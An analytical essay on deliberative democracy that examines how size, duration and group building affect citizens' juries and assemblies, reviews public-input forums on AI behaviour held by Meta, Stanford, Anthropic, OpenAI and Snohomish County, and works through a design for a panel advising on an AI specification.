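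To calculate a group's score, researchers ask each person privately to sort about 20 to 40 statements on the issue by how much they agree with them, and to rank a short list of policies. For every pair of people, they calculate one correlation between how the two sorted the statements and another between how they ranked the policies. The closer these correlations are to each other, the more consistent the pair is. The researchers then combine the results for all pairs into the group's score, which is usually between 0 and 1.

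For example, two members of a panel on AI purchases might agree closely about the risks and the nuisance of approval requests, with a correlation of 0.8, but rank the possible rules in nearly opposite ways, with a correlation of −0.4. On a graph of one correlation against the other, this pair would be (0.8 + 0.4)/√2 = 0.85 from the line of perfect consistency, which lowers the group's score. Two members who disagreed about those issues as much as they disagreed about the rules would be on the line. A group can therefore score well without consensus, as long as its members' disagreements about the rules match their disagreements about the issues.

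The Bloomfield Track jury improved the most, from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues explain that political campaigning had divided jurors over what to do with the road, although they agreed about much of what mattered. After four days, their preferences reflected that agreement.

Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums. Niemeyer and colleagues expected longer forums to do better, but after they allowed for other differences, the estimated effect of an extra day was slightly negative (−0.07) and not significant. Seventeen of the forums lasted between three and four days, one lasted two days and one a single day. With so little variation, the estimate is compatible with an extra day doing harm or a moderate amount of good, and organisers can't use it to judge whether ten days would be better than four.

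The simple averages are also inconclusive. The score rose by an average of 0.16 in the ten three-day forums and 0.19 in the five four-day forums, but the four-day average falls to about 0.10 without the Bloomfield Track jury. In the one-day forum, 165 people considered a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and the score rose by 0.13. People may be able to handle a narrow local question like this in a day.

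How a forum began was more strongly associated with its results. Niemeyer and colleagues sorted the forums into five levels by how much each did to build a working group before the main discussion. The averages in the table come from the published scores for each forum.

| Level of group building | Forums | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Little or no introduction | 1 | −0.13 |
| 2. Formal introductions | 3 | +0.04 |
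| 3. Organisers explain the norms of good discussion | 4 | +0.13 |
| 4. Members work out their own rules for discussion | 10 | +0.20 |
| 5. Members' own rules, plus training such as mindfulness | 1 | +0.24 |

The improvement from one level to the next is consistent, but the forums also differed in topic, size and organisers. The only forum at the lowest level, the Australian Citizens' Parliament, had about 150 members and a complex subject, either of which could explain its poor result. The fairest comparison is between two groups in Uppsala, Sweden, that each spent three days on the same topic. The score rose by 0.19 in the group briefed on norms and by 0.24 in the group given the fullest preparation. The 0.05 difference between them is small for groups of about 25 people. A control group that only answered the questionnaires fell by 0.12.

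Group building mattered more when the subject was complex. Niemeyer and colleagues rated complexity from 1 to 4, based on how many options a forum had to consider, how technical the issue was, and whether it was local or international. They found that complexity reduced scores much less when group building was strong than when it was weak. A panel asked to review a whole behaviour specification would rate highly on all three criteria, so its organisers would have good reason to spend some of the first day on how members will work together, even though this leaves less time for the rules.

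Only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated in the 19 forums provided complete data. If people who found the discussion confusing were less likely to finish the questionnaires, the scores are too high. The index also doesn't measure whether members' recommendations were useful. It can still be used to check the Queensland finding about information, because Niemeyer and colleagues estimate that discussion improved scores at least as much as information did. Jurors may work out how their opinions fit together mostly during discussion, even if they change those opinions mostly while learning.

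### Where the four-day minimum comes from

The OECD's minimum of four full days in person is close to what practitioners recommend. *What does the standard say?*, by Involve, a British charity that runs citizens' assemblies, sets a minimum of 30 hours over four days and a higher standard of 45 hours over six. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* also recommends at least four full days, often spread over several months.

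All three justify the recommended minimum by saying that members have to learn, weigh the evidence and agree on recommendations. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the minimum is four days rather than three or six. Four days is close to what organisers already do. In the OECD's data, citizens' juries met for an average of 4.1 days, and the average across all formats was 3.7 days.

The OECD could not have derived a minimum deliberation time from assemblies' results with the data it had. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report that the most common form of evaluation was an anonymous survey of participants, used in 67% of cases. Academics analysed 17% of cases, and independent evaluators examined 7%. Organisers should take it seriously when participants report feeling rushed, but participants can't know what they would have recommended after another two days.

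The four-day minimum is therefore a practitioners' judgment based on experience rather than a measured threshold. The health trial stopped at 20 hours, well below Involve's minimum of 30, and the longest of the 19 forums lasted four days. These studies provide evidence about events up to roughly the recommended minimum and almost none about longer ones. Research doesn't establish whether a developer's two-day panel is long enough.

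Practice varies widely by format. The table gives Česnulaitytė's averages for the main formats, excluding citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and deliberative polls.

| Format | People per panel | Meeting days | First to last meeting | Panels counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | 2 weeks | 19 | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' Initiative Review | 22 | 4.4 | Under a week | 8 | Statement of key facts for voters |
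| Planning cell | 24 | 3.2 | Under a week | 247 | Joint report |
| Citizens' council | 15 | 1.7 | 1 week | 24 | Joint recommendations |
| World Wide Views | 120 | 1.0 | Under a week | 150 | Votes on proposals |
| Citizens' dialogue | 148 | 2.1 | 4 weeks | 112 | Broad ideas or recommendations |
| G1000 | 346 | 1.7 | 4 weeks | 12 | Votes on proposals |

Formats with more than 100 people last about two days or less on average, and their members mostly vote, answer questionnaires or suggest broad ideas. Organisers who want a detailed text usually bring together a few dozen people for three or four days. Consensus conferences, which have averaged only 16 members, are the closest precedent for questions about AI models because governments have often used them for new technologies.

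Citizens' assemblies are the exception because they are both large and long. An average assembly has 90 members and meets for 18.8 days, which takes about 1,700 days of members' time in total, compared with about 140 for an average jury. None of the evaluations above tests whether an assembly's recommendations are better by a similar ratio.

These averages date from 2020. OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* now reports 733 cases from 1979 to 2023, more than twice as many as the averages cover, and OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* reports 716 cases in 28 OECD countries over the same period, so typical sizes and lengths may have changed.

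### Longer assemblies and the people who can attend them

A longer assembly doesn't necessarily spend longer on each question. The Bloomfield Track jury spent four days considering one road, while the Irish Citizens' Assembly, with 100 members, covered five subjects. If an assembly of average length covered five subjects equally, it would have less than four days for each, about as long as a jury has for one. Organisers can, however, give a difficult subject more time than the others.

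The 28 members of the Toronto Planning Review Panel had four days of training, then held 11 full-day meetings between 2015 and 2017 to advise the city on planning questions as they arose. Members of a panel like this learn the background once, so later questions need fewer hours. The disadvantage is that all 28 have to remain available for two years.

Extra meeting days can add little to the total time an assembly takes, because most of that time goes to preparation. According to DemocracyNext, organisers typically need at least two months to secure a commitment from the authorities and design an assembly, and up to two more to recruit members. Meeting for four days instead of two, by adding a second weekend, would add a week to about four months of preparation. Spreading the four days over several months would add much more.

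Spreading out the meetings can also reduce attendance. In the health trial, 74% of people assigned to the 20-hour panel and 75% of those assigned to the two-hour meeting turned up, compared with 68% for the two methods that held their sessions a week apart. Chance would not easily explain this difference, which suggests that repeated commitments may be a greater obstacle than one long weekend. But both of the spread-out methods involved online sessions, which may have put some people off. Involve's standard calls for several meetings with time between them for reflection, so organisers who follow it may have to accept lower attendance.

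The trial's attendance figures come from people who had already agreed to the method they were assigned. Only about a third of recruits were willing to take part in whichever of the four methods they were assigned, and the rest had ruled out at least one. In a real assembly, people who can't spare the time decline the invitation, and the organisers never learn what they would have said.

Participation also varied with education and age. Across all arms of the trial, including the reading group, 79% of recruits with a college degree took part, compared with 68% of those with no education beyond high school. Carman and colleagues did not break these figures down by method, so it is unclear whether longer events widen the gap. Participation was high among recruits over 65 (84%), perhaps because fewer of them had jobs or young children.

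There is little sign that 20 hours in two and a half days exhausted the panel's members. Of the 98 who attended, 95 completed the questionnaires, a higher proportion than for any other method. They rated the value of the experience at 3.7 out of 4 on average, the same as for the six-hour method and slightly higher than for the other two. These ratings can't show whether people were concentrating less by the last afternoon, and members of an assembly that meets for 11 months face a different kind of fatigue.

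Some people leave because they are losing the argument. In a three-and-a-half-day forum on climate change, the most sceptical members behaved strategically while decision-makers were present. Niemeyer and colleagues report that these members abandoned the process once they realised their views would not prevail, and that the group's reasoning score then improved. An organiser who looked only at the score would have counted this as progress, although the forum had lost a minority view it had managed to recruit. Assemblies should therefore record how many people leave, who they are and what opinions they held at the start.

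Pressure to agree can also build as a long process nears its end. Members of British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, which was writing a referendum question, felt pressure towards the end to join a consensus so that their proposal would have more influence. More days would not have removed that incentive, but a private ballot or a minority report would have let dissenters stay in the process without giving up their position.

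Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė argue that dropout stays lower when decision-makers commit to responding to the recommendations, because members want to know that their time matters. Such a commitment costs an AI developer less than extra days would. But Niemeyer and colleagues found some evidence that, on very complex subjects, people reasoned less well when their decisions directly affected policy. If a developer promises to reply publicly to each recommendation, without promising to adopt it, members may have a reason to stay but less reason to bargain.

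Paying members or covering their expenses removes some of the barriers to a longer assembly. In the 172 cases for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data, 44% of organisers paid members, 13% covered only transport or other expenses, and 43% offered nothing. Most of the unpaid cases were local, where attending costs people less. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate of 2019 to 2020 paid a daily allowance, compensated members who could prove they had lost income from work, and covered travel, meals, accommodation and up to €18 an hour for childcare.

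At the French rate, childcare for an eight-hour day costs €144, or €576 for a four-day jury and about €2,700 for an assembly of average length. Payment also can't help a nurse whose hospital won't let her change shifts, or someone whose elderly parent refuses to be looked after by a stranger. These people are more likely to be able to attend for one weekend than for nine.

A panel can meet the standard quotas for age, gender, location and income or education and still include no single parents or night workers. An organiser planning a long assembly could ask about care duties and working hours on the recruitment form, then compare the answers of those who accept with official statistics.

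## Forums held so far on how AI should behave

Since 2023, AI developers, researchers and at least one county government have asked groups of ordinary people how AI should behave or how others should use it. The table lists the main exercises. "Not stated" means the organisers' public summaries give no figure.

| Organiser and subject | Date | Panel size | Table size | Contact hours | Decision rule | What the developer did |
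|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford: chatbots | October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | 8–12 | About 6 | Private questionnaire | Credits the forum with influencing notifications, chatbot memory and a neutral default |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project: a public constitution | 2023 | About 1,000 | No discussion | None | Votes on short statements | Trained a research model on the result |
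| Meta and Stanford: AI agents | October 2024 | 887 in five countries | 8–10 | Not stated | Private questionnaire | Names no change |
| OpenAI: the Model Spec | Published August 2025 | About 1,000 | No discussion | None | Individual rankings | Adopted some changes and declined others |
| Stanford: Colorado's AI law | October 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | Not stated | Not stated | Private questionnaire | No developer involved |
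| Stanford and six companies: AI agents | November 2025 | 503 in two countries | 8–10 | Not stated | Private questionnaire | Names no change |
| Meta and Stanford: AI wearables | November 2025 | 319 in the US, 261 in India | 8–10 | Not stated | Private questionnaire | Briefs its product teams |
| Snohomish County, Washington: AI in local government | By November 2026 | 40 | Not stated | About 25 | Joint recommendations, threshold not stated | No developer involved |

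The table sizes of 8–10 come from Meta's general description of its forums. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, ran five of the eight exercises as deliberative polls. Only the Snohomish County assembly wrote joint recommendations, and it considered a local government's use of AI rather than model behaviour.

### Meta's forums on chatbots and agents

Meta held its first forum on generative AI online, over a weekend in October 2023. It chose four countries where it has many users: Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The four national groups, each of between 336 and 414 people, deliberated separately in their own languages. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its panels of volunteers. Of these, a third expressed interest in the forum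 and 9.4% attended. That is higher than the 2% to 5% of people who typically accept an invitation to an assembly, but everyone YouGov approached had already signed up to answer surveys.

A reporter from Democracy Technologies, an online publication, watched some of the discussions. There were two sessions of about three hours. In each, people talked in rooms of 8 to 12 and then put questions to a panel of six experts. Software moderated the rooms and limited each turn to 45 seconds.

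The agenda had 38 proposals for six hours, or about nine and a half minutes each. In a room of ten, that is less than a minute per person per proposal, and expert panels took up part of the time. Some proposals were variations on one question, so people didn't have to start from scratch each time. Still, the shortest method in the American health trial gave groups of twelve two hours for a single case study.

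Meta's forum had a control group of 1,108 people, who answered both questionnaires but did not attend. Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's change in opinion from the participants' change on each of 36 questions. The difference was statistically significant on 11 questions in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. In total, 30 of 144 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about seven. If the questions were independent, chance would produce four or more in a single country about one time in ten, so the American result is weak evidence that the forum changed people's minds.

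The table shows the largest change in each country, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Country | Proposal | Change relative to controls |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.15 |
| Germany | Take information mainly from organisations in the user's country | +1.01 |
| Spain | Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.99 |
| United States | Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −0.60 |

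Meta says it also used the results on chatbot memory. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* cites an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. But participants largely agreed on this before the forum, so Meta could have learned it from an ordinary survey. Their average rating of the proposal before deliberating was between 6.9 and 7.9 in all four countries. In Brazil and the United States, deliberation mainly strengthened people's objection to a chatbot using past conversations without telling them.

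Despite its size, the control group is an imperfect match for the people who attended. The organisers divided interested people into an invited group and a control group, but only 39% of those invited came, while 74% of the controls completed the second questionnaire. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people willing to fill in another questionnaire. In Germany, the two groups' answers differed significantly on 13 of the 36 questions before the event, when about two would be expected by chance. Subtracting the controls' change adjusts for different starting points, but not for the possibility that keener people would have changed their minds more even without the event.

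A year later, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, 887 people took part. They supported agents that ask clarifying questions, and agents that remember earlier conversations if users are told and have controls. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes the event as five independent deliberations, with 1,033 people in the control group. The panels averaged 177 people, compared with 386 in 2023. If the panels were random samples, the smaller size would widen the margin of error for each country from about 5 points to more than 7.

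### Views of AI before and after

Stanford has asked participants in several forums whether AI has a positive impact on their lives. In all eleven national panels for which it gives figures, the share who thought so rose during the event. The increases ranged from 1 percentage point (South Africa, 2024) to 12 points (Turkey, 2024) and are not adjusted for a control group.

A company that sells AI products has an interest in this result, so it matters whether the same thing happens elsewhere. *Science and Technology*, a collection of news and publications from Stanford's research centre CDDRL, includes a summary of an experiment by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues on AI in the public sector. Participants in a deliberative poll considered the use of AI in refugee placement, a welfare-to-work programme and parole decisions. They became more supportive overall after learning about the three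 cases, and this study did have a control group. But Fishkin and Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, were among its authors, so it is not an independent check on the lab's methods.

The American figures also suggest that a panel's conclusions can go out of date. Before deliberating, 49.8% of the 2023 participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. Among the 2025 participants, 38.2% thought so before deliberating and 47.2% afterwards. The drop of nearly 12 points between the two samples is larger than the 9-point rise during the second event, and probably too large to be chance. A developer that relied on the 2023 panel's final figure of 54.4% would have overestimated how favourably the 2025 participants saw AI's impact, even after they had deliberated.

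### Agents that act for a user

The forum closest to the question of purchases was in November 2025, when Stanford and its partners Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal brought together 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it.

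This finding supports a confirmation step before an agent spends a large sum, but it doesn't establish how large the sum should be or how many requests a week would be too many. It is consistent with OpenAI's existing rule, under which an agent can agree a budget for a whole trip and ask once before booking. It is also consistent with a rule that requires separate approval for the flight, the hotel and the taxi.

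Participants in both countries also wanted agents to adapt to local culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they preferred agents to ask users about their culture rather than infer it from their location or language. Both preferences are reasonable, but each adds to the number of questions an agent asks. A panel would have to consider them together to decide which questions are worth the interruption.

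Siu said that more companies would join a second forum later in 2026. Its results were not yet available in July. That month, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's symposium page, *Understanding AI Adoption*, listed only the 2025 forum.

### The wearables forum and the undecided

In the same month, Meta and Stanford asked separate panels in the United States and India about AI glasses, which can process and record what the wearer sees. Deciding when glasses should record resembles deciding when an agent should buy something, because in both cases the designer has to choose whether the system acts alone, asks first or waits for an instruction.

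The table shows how the 319 American participants rated three proposals before and after deliberating, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. The last column includes people who gave no answer.

| Proposal | Support | In the middle | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user controls processing, and the glasses capture only on instruction | 72.5% → 85.5% | 9.0% → 9.2% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% |
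| The glasses work out what to capture but ask first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 14.4% → 16.7% | 29.4% → 32.9% | 14.9% → 4.4% |
| The glasses decide on their own what to capture | 18.2% → 16.0% | 13.8% → 7.4% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |

Support for user control rose by 13 points, but fewer than 13% of participants may have changed sides, because the share answering "don't know" fell by 8.1 points. If those people had divided in the same proportions as everyone else, support would have risen by 6.5 points without anyone abandoning an earlier opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, support rose from 81% to 87%, about half of the overall increase.

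The apparent rise in support for glasses that ask first also disappears when participants without an opinion are excluded. Support rose by 4.7 points among all participants, but among those who gave an opinion it was 48.5% before deliberation and 48.1% after. The average rating barely changed, from 5.57 to 5.61 out of 10. Undecided participants joined both sides, so a developer who saw only the support figures for all participants would wrongly think deliberation had made the idea more popular.

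For glasses that decide on their own, support fell by only two points while opposition rose by 18. Nearly all of that rise was matched by a drop in the share of people in the middle or undecided. These totals don't show who changed their minds, because an undecided person may have become a supporter while a supporter became an opponent. To find out, a developer would need Stanford to publish each person's two answers side by side, without names.

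A change from "don't know" to an opinion is still useful to a developer. Few people have thought about when a pair of glasses should record, and the event is meant to give them a chance to do so. The change shows what people tend to conclude when they first consider the question, but it provides little evidence about whether the arguments would persuade someone who disagrees.

In the Indian panel, by contrast, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that support for user control was 81.0% before deliberation and 81.2% after. Only 2.2% of the 261 participants were undecided at the start, so there were few undecided people to win over. However, support for glasses that decide on their own fell from 52.5% to 39.4%, and opposition rose from 30.1% to 51.8%, although only 3% had been undecided on that proposal. Indian participants changed their minds on that question, so undecided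 people can't explain every large shift in these forums.

The Indian panel was also a poor match for the country's population, although Stanford calls it representative. Most Indians live in rural areas, but 63% of the panel lived in cities. In addition, 45% had a degree and 62% were men. People outside the cities might have different views on being recorded by a stranger's glasses.

### What the control group could add

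Both wearables panels had a control group. In the United States, the control group closely resembled the participants in age, sex and education, and the two groups gave similar ratings to all but two proposals before the event. Stanford's report on the American panel does not include the control group's later answers, so readers can't subtract that group's change from the participants' 13-point rise.

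If support for user control had also risen by four points in the control group, for example, the forum's effect would be nine points. If the control group had also become less likely to answer "don't know" when asked again, some of the fall from 10.0% to 1.9% would be due to repeated questioning.

Stanford also tested what the American participants had learned. The share who could identify the meaning of "hallucination", when a model states something false as if it were true, rose from 38% to 55%. The share who could describe frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, rose from 51% to 79%. But only 13% knew at the end what kind of data language models use, compared with 12% at the start. Stanford concludes that deliberation clarified definitions without necessarily improving people's understanding of how AI works.

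People can say when they want to be recorded without knowing how a model learns, but technical knowledge could matter more for other parts of a specification. For example, someone deciding whether an agent should act on its guess about a user's wishes ought to know how often such guesses are wrong. After the event, 45% of these participants could not pick out the definition of a hallucination.

### Support for rules that conflict

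A deliberative poll can leave the developer with several popular answers to one question. Participants in the wearables forum rated each proposal separately, so they could support two that were incompatible. In India, 74.1% thought governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public and 71.4% thought people should decide for themselves, which means at least 45% supported both.

The same thing happened with recording. In the United States, 85.5% wanted the glasses to capture only on instruction, and 46.0% supported glasses that work out what to capture and then ask. At least 31% supported both, although glasses can have only one as their default. Someone who rates both highly may have a clear favourite or may consider either acceptable. A developer looking for a compromise could find out which by having participants rank the options as well as rate them.

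The wording of the proposals may also have influenced the results. The second proposal has the glasses "interrupt my experience to ask me for permission first", which states the drawback of asking. The proposal for user control omits its own drawbacks, such as the effort of giving an instruction each time and the moments a wearer would miss. The briefing materials gave arguments on both sides, which would reduce the effect of this difference, but some of the gap between 85.5% and 46.0% could still come from the wording.

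### Larger exercises without discussion

Two developers have each consulted about 1,000 people without holding any discussion. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input to technology, consulted that many people to draft a constitution for AI, according to Tech Policy Press. In the exercise, which became known as Collective Constitutional AI, the participants, all American, voted online on short statements about how an AI model should behave and could add their own. Anthropic combined the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a small research model on it.

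Anthropic used statements that members of the public had voted on to write a constitution for a model. This is the most direct route from public opinion to a model's behaviour that any developer has described. Readers can compare the statements with the constitution, and the constitution with the model's behaviour. But Anthropic left out statements that divided the participants, and nobody had to explain a vote or answer an objection. The result shows what most participants already agreed on, and is less informative about questions such as purchases by AI agents, where people disagree or haven't yet formed an opinion.

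OpenAI's 2025 exercise also relied on individual judgments. In an earlier post about the Model Spec, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. For the published version, it recruited English readers living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed five to twenty prompts.

OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with its written specification by having one of its reasoning models, which it calls the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same answers according to that document. People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

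The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of public support for the specification. The ranker had to interpret vague passages, and OpenAI warns that a different model might interpret them differently. OpenAI had also trained the underlying model on data about human preferences, which may partly explain its agreement with people. Participants never read the specification, so someone might prefer the answer it favours but object to the rule behind it.

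OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. For one conversation, the researcher, unlike the automated method, noticed that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. Having a researcher read every response would be impractical with many more participants.

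Some of the adopted changes clarified wording where participants already agreed with the principle. OpenAI did not adopt changes in two areas, citing practical reasons. Participants might have overlooked wider risks, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. They may also have judged answers about erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

These are good reasons for caution, but an assembly could discuss them. OpenAI staff weighed the risk of mass persuasion on the participants' behalf. If OpenAI had instead brought fifty of the participants back for a weekend and explained the risk, they might have withdrawn their proposal or suggested a narrower one.

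### Panels on AI laws and local services

Two other recent panels dealt with rules for people who use AI rather than how a developer's model should act. In October 2025, Stanford held a deliberative poll on a Colorado law about predictive systems that help make decisions in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants nationally and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively.

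The Colorado panel was too small to measure opinion precisely. With 52 participants and 67 controls, the two groups' final answers would have to differ by about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, compared with about nine points for the national groups. A panel of 52 could write thoughtful recommendations on the law, but a deliberative poll produces only numerical results.

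In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to consider how their local government should use AI, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an event page from the American research organisation New America. They discussed bias and accuracy, the environmental effects of data centres, and how AI could make county services more efficient. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations "with strong consensus".

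The assembly's members spent more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. That is half an hour for each proposed recommendation, including time spent learning, compared with less than ten minutes per proposal in Meta's 2023 forum. Unlike Meta's participants, who received ready-made proposals, the residents had to write their own. The assembly was close in length to the average citizens' jury in the OECD's data.

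The list of approved proposals doesn't show how the assembly treated minority views. More than 15 proposals failed, and nearly half the residents may have supported some of them, depending on the approval threshold.

### Who paid and who asked the questions

Developers have paid for or helped to organise most of these exercises. Anthropic and OpenAI ran consultations about their own models, and Meta says it invests in its forums. Stanford names the six companies in the 2025 forum on agents as collaborators but does not say what each contributed.

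Outsiders had some influence on the materials. An advisory committee vetted the briefings for Meta's forums and supplied many of the experts. For the forum on agents, the reviewers included academics in India, the American civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it was involved. Such reviewers can catch an unfair description of a proposal, but they are less likely to add a question that the companies would rather not ask.

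In 2023, two Meta teams and Stanford jointly chose the discussion topics. Canning Malkin, who researches citizens' assemblies, argued in an interview with Democracy Technologies that organisers who choose the agenda limit what participants can recommend. Meta now looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad enough to affect more than one product. Those criteria suit long-lasting principles, but Meta still decides which of its products' problems meet them.

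Meta also made no commitment in advance about how it would respond to the 2023 results. Some participants were unsure why Meta was consulting them and what it would do with their answers. Kris Rose, who led the company's work on the forum, said it was fair to ask for more commitment and that companies were new to this kind of exercise.

### Size, minority views and the final text

No organiser in the table is known to have varied panel size, room size or hours to test their effect. The 2023 forum had four panels of similar size on the same schedule. Later forums had smaller panels but also different countries and subjects, so comparing the forums would reveal little about the effect of panel size.

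Stanford may already have data that would help show how group size affects deliberation. The 2023 forum had 166 small groups of 8 to 12 people, with an average of about nine. Researchers could compare opinion change in the smallest and largest groups, although attendance may have affected both the size of a group and the quality of its discussion. They could also calculate how much more alike opinions became within each group, which organisers need to know to calculate a panel's real margin of error.

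The percentages from a deliberative poll show how many people hold a minority view, but not why they hold it. In the American wearables forum, 16% of participants still supported glasses that decide on their own what to capture. Stanford's report includes one argument for this, that such glasses could help people with disabilities interpret their surroundings without constantly having to grant permission. Meta's shorter summary, *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, omits this argument and reports broad support for user control and people's views on who should set the rules.

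Meta's product teams receive briefings on the forum and may have heard the argument there. But a designer who read only the summary would have no reason to consider an exception for a blind user. Such an exception might not reduce the majority's control over their own glasses, so a summary of majority opinion can easily omit it.

The Meta forum most clearly connected to a specific product was about bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, not generative AI. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part in 2022. Meta says the forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public worlds. Anyone can check that the tool exists, but not whether Meta would have introduced it without the forum.

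Meta's account of the 2023 chatbot forum is less specific. Meta mentions a neutral default for AI agents, which is close to a rule in a behaviour specification, but doesn't quote the rule, give its date or describe what it replaced. The published summaries of the 2024 and 2025 forums list no changes, although Meta has promised periodic updates and says implementation can take time.

Only the two exercises without discussion have led to documented changes in a written specification or constitution. Participants in Stanford's forums discussed AI behaviour for hours and produced ratings, which Meta says it used in product decisions. None of these developers has yet published a rule alongside the deliberating panel's recommendation that led to it.

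## Choosing size and hours for an AI specification: a worked design

Suppose a developer wants public input on 20 disputed rules in its behaviour specification, including one on when an agent should ask before buying something. It can pay for 4,000 hours of participants' time. The developer could bring together 500 people for 8 hours each, 100 people for 40 hours each, or four separate panels of 25 people for 40 hours each.

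### Three ways to spend 4,000 hours

The comparison assumes that organisers draw members at random from the whole public and that everyone they choose attends. Members spend half their hours in discussion at tables of five and the other half hearing experts, reading and voting. Every rule gets equal time, everyone at a table speaks for the same amount of time, and the facilitator's remarks take no time. Real panels would not meet most of these assumptions.

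| | 500 people, 8 hours | 100 people, 40 hours | Four panels of 25, 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of error | ±4.4 points | ±9.8 points | ±19.6 points each, ±9.8 combined |
| Margin if answers at a table correlate at 0.1 | ±5.2 points | ±11.6 points | ±23.2 points each, ±11.6 combined |
| Expected holders of a 5% view | 25 | 5 | 1.25 each, 5 in total |
| Chance that a panel has no holder | Almost zero | 0.6% | 28% each |
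| Table discussion per rule | 12 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Speaking time per person per rule | 2.4 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Smallest difference a second panel could reveal | 9 points, if organisers split the panel in two | 20 points, if organisers split the panel in two | 28 points between any two panels |

The combined margins treat the four panels as one sample, so they are too narrow if one speaker sways a whole panel.

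In all three designs, each rule gets 20 hours of discussion across all the tables, and people who hold the 5% view speak for one of those hours. The developer can hear from 25 of them for 2.4 minutes each or from five for 12 minutes each. In 2.4 minutes a person can state an opinion and a reason for it, but probably can't also answer an objection and suggest a compromise.

The panel of 500 is therefore best for measuring support for options that someone has already written. Even then, about one of the 20 results is likely to miss the true figure by more than its margin of error. This panel is also the hardest to recruit. If 4% of those invited accept, organisers have to invite at least 12,500 people, compared with 2,500 for either of the other designs.

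Adding rules quickly uses up the time for each one.

| Rules | Speaking time per person per rule, 8 hours | Speaking time per person per rule, 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 minutes | 4 hours |
| 5 | 9.6 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 10 | 4.8 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 20 | 2.4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 40 | 1.2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 29 seconds | 2.4 minutes |

These figures leave out work that takes about the same time however long the event is. If members need two hours of table time to get to know one another and learn how a language model works, speaking time per person on each of 20 rules falls from 2.4 minutes to 1.2 in the 8-hour design and from 12 minutes to 10.8 in the 40-hour designs. Members who write joint recommendations also need time for drafting. If drafting takes ten hours of table time, a 40-hour panel has 6 minutes per person per rule for discussion instead of 12.

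Organisers of the large panel could instead split the 500 people into five groups of 100 and give each group four rules. Each rule would then have the same margin of error and expected number of holders as in the 40-hour panel of 100, and nobody would give up more than a day. Speaking time would fall to 6 minutes per rule, however, because all 500 people would need the two-hour introduction to discuss only four rules each.

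Dividing the rules also means that nobody considers them together. A developer should therefore keep rules that compete for the user's attention in the same group, such as those on when an agent asks before buying something, deleting a file or sending a message.

### Several panels on the same question

Four panels of 25 are a weak check on one another's votes. If 60% of the public would favour a rule after deliberating, each panel has an 85% chance of voting for it, so all four would do so only about half the time. If all 20 rules had 60% support, the developer should expect at least one panel to vote against about ten of them, even if every panel had identical speakers and facilitators.

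The panels' reasons are more informative. If each panel has a 50% chance of thinking of a particular compromise, such as a spending limit that each user sets, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the four will. If all four think of it separately, it is unlikely to be the idea of one persuasive speaker. Organisers should publish each panel's votes, proposals and reasons, because a combined percentage would hide the disagreements and the ideas that recurred.

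A small panel also makes it easier for people with rare views to find each other. Organisers can seat a panel of 25 at five tables of five so that, over six sessions, every member shares a table with each of the other 24 exactly once. Any two members who hold the same rare view are therefore certain to meet. In a panel of 100, each member shares a table with at most 24 of the other 99 over six sessions at tables of five.

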